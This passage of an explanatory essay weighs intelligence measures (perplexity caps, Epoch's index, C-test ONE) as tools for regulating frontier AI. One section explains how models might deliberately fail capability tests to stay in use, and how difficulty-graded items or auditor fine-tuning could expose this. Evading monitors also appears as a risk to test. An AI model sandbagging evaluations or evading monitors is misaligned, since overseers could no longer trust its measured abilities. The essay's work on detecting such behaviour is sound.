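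Larsen and colleagues share this last worry, since unused improvements could leak to competitors or let a lab catch up very quickly once the limit loosened. They still support the proposal. They argue that a stockpile of improvements does harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that the lack of a limit on reinforcement learning makes the rule incomplete but not harmful, because other measures could fill the gap.

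They concede it is plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems despite the limit on perplexity. This concession is more damaging than they allow because, if it is right, the limit would slow many things but not the development that most needs slowing.

### What could replace perplexity?

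Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a capability score for the finished model (such as Epoch's index), tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the labs to check the results.

A universal test could provide the capability score. The existing candidates have different weaknesses.

| | Counts reinforcement learning | Continues past human level | Can grade a task before any model solves it |
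|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | Yes, down to an unknown floor | Not applicable, as there are no separate tasks |
| Epoch's index | Yes | Yes, while people keep making harder benchmarks | No |
| C-test ONE | Yes | Probably, but nobody has tested people | Yes, though it has few very hard items |

Epoch's index is the most practical of the three today because it draws on many kinds of work. C-test ONE can rate tasks in advance, but it only covers puzzles about patterns. A regulator would have more reason to trust C-test ONE's scores, which are measured in bits, if models that passed, say, 200 bits also shared some ability that matters outside the test.

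### Ability is not danger

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out much of what makes a system dangerous. Legg and Hutter's formula scores how well an agent pursues rewards, whatever the rewards are for. A system that designs vaccines and one that designs pathogens could have the same score. The harm a system does also depends on what it can access, who is using it and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

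Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes three measures, none of which is a test score: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last two concern the setting in which AI is developed and used. Lorica likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

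A general score is still useful because ability limits what a system can do, whatever its aims. An agent that cannot plan ten steps ahead will not carry out a ten-step attack, even if someone asks it to. But ruling out such an attack requires an upper bound on the agent's ability, and tests mostly provide lower bounds, because a low score may also come from a poor test harness or a lack of effort by the agent.

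### Models that hold back

"Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test" raises the concern that an agent would fail on purpose to keep the environments easy. A safety limit on test scores creates a stronger motive to fail, since a low score might let a model stay in use or let its developer keep training it.

Measuring perplexity offers some protection against deception by the model itself. The examiner takes the probabilities from the raw model, before reinforcement learning has taught it to work toward goals, so the model is less likely to approach the test strategically. The developer can still hide the model's abilities, so Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model briefly to bring them out.

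Calculated difficulty offers another way to check for deliberate failure. On C-test ONE, success should fall as the number of bits rises, so a model that failed easy items and solved hard ones would look suspicious. A model could avoid this pattern by solving everything up to 100 bits and failing everything above, but it would have to judge the difficulty of each item well. That is hard because the calculated difficulty of a series can differ so much from how hard it looks. Nobody has tried this as a test for deliberate failure, but the experiment would be easy to run because researchers could instruct a strong model to imitate a weaker one.

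### Tests for particular hazards

An average score over many tasks is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A biosecurity official would learn more from a direct test in biology. Direct tests would also be better for cyberattacks and for evading monitors, which is why Kaplan lists evading monitors separately.

But thorough hazard tests are expensive. Hernández-Orallo, who sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, points to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper in *Science* that the Office led. Under proportionality, a general principle of EU law, a measure must suit its aim and impose no greater burden than the aim requires. For AI testing, this would mean matching the effort to the risk.

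General test scores could help evaluators decide which models to examine closely. Suppose a full biosecurity evaluation takes six specialists a month, and 200 new models come out in a year. Evaluating them all would take 100 specialists working full time that year. If a cheap general test showed that only 20 of the models were capable enough to be a concern, ten specialists could do the work.

A general test would miss dangerous specialized programs. A program that only designs proteins would get a very low score on C-test ONE, just as Deep Blue came near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking. An examiner would have to select models for hazard tests by purpose and training data as well as by general ability. The general score would save work mostly on chatbots and other broad systems, whose abilities nobody can guess from their purpose.

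### A spur to development

A good measure of intelligence also helps people build intelligent machines. Dowe presented this as an advantage in *Keeping tabs on Skynet*, a Tech Wire Asia article about the 2011 experiment, where he said such tests could help "not only in assessing the progress of AI, but in driving development".

C-test ONE shows how a test could bring AGI sooner. Hernández-Orallo attributes the recent progress of reasoning models in mathematics and software to problems whose answers are easy to verify. His generator produces such problems with little effort and rates the difficulty of each. A developer could use it to train a model on slightly harder series every day. Keeping the test items secret would not prevent this, because the generator's code is public. The training might improve only the model's skill at series, which would make the test a poor measure of its general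 reasoning. If it improved general reasoning as well, the test would have sped up the development of the systems it was meant to give warning of.

Publishing perplexity has a similar drawback. Pachocki acknowledges that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a lab that learns it is behind may speed up. But the leading labs already measure their own losses every time they train a model. Governments and the public had almost no such figures before November 2026, so they probably learned more from the two curves than the labs did. Publishing a generator of training problems is harder to defend this way, because it is more useful to a lab than to a government.
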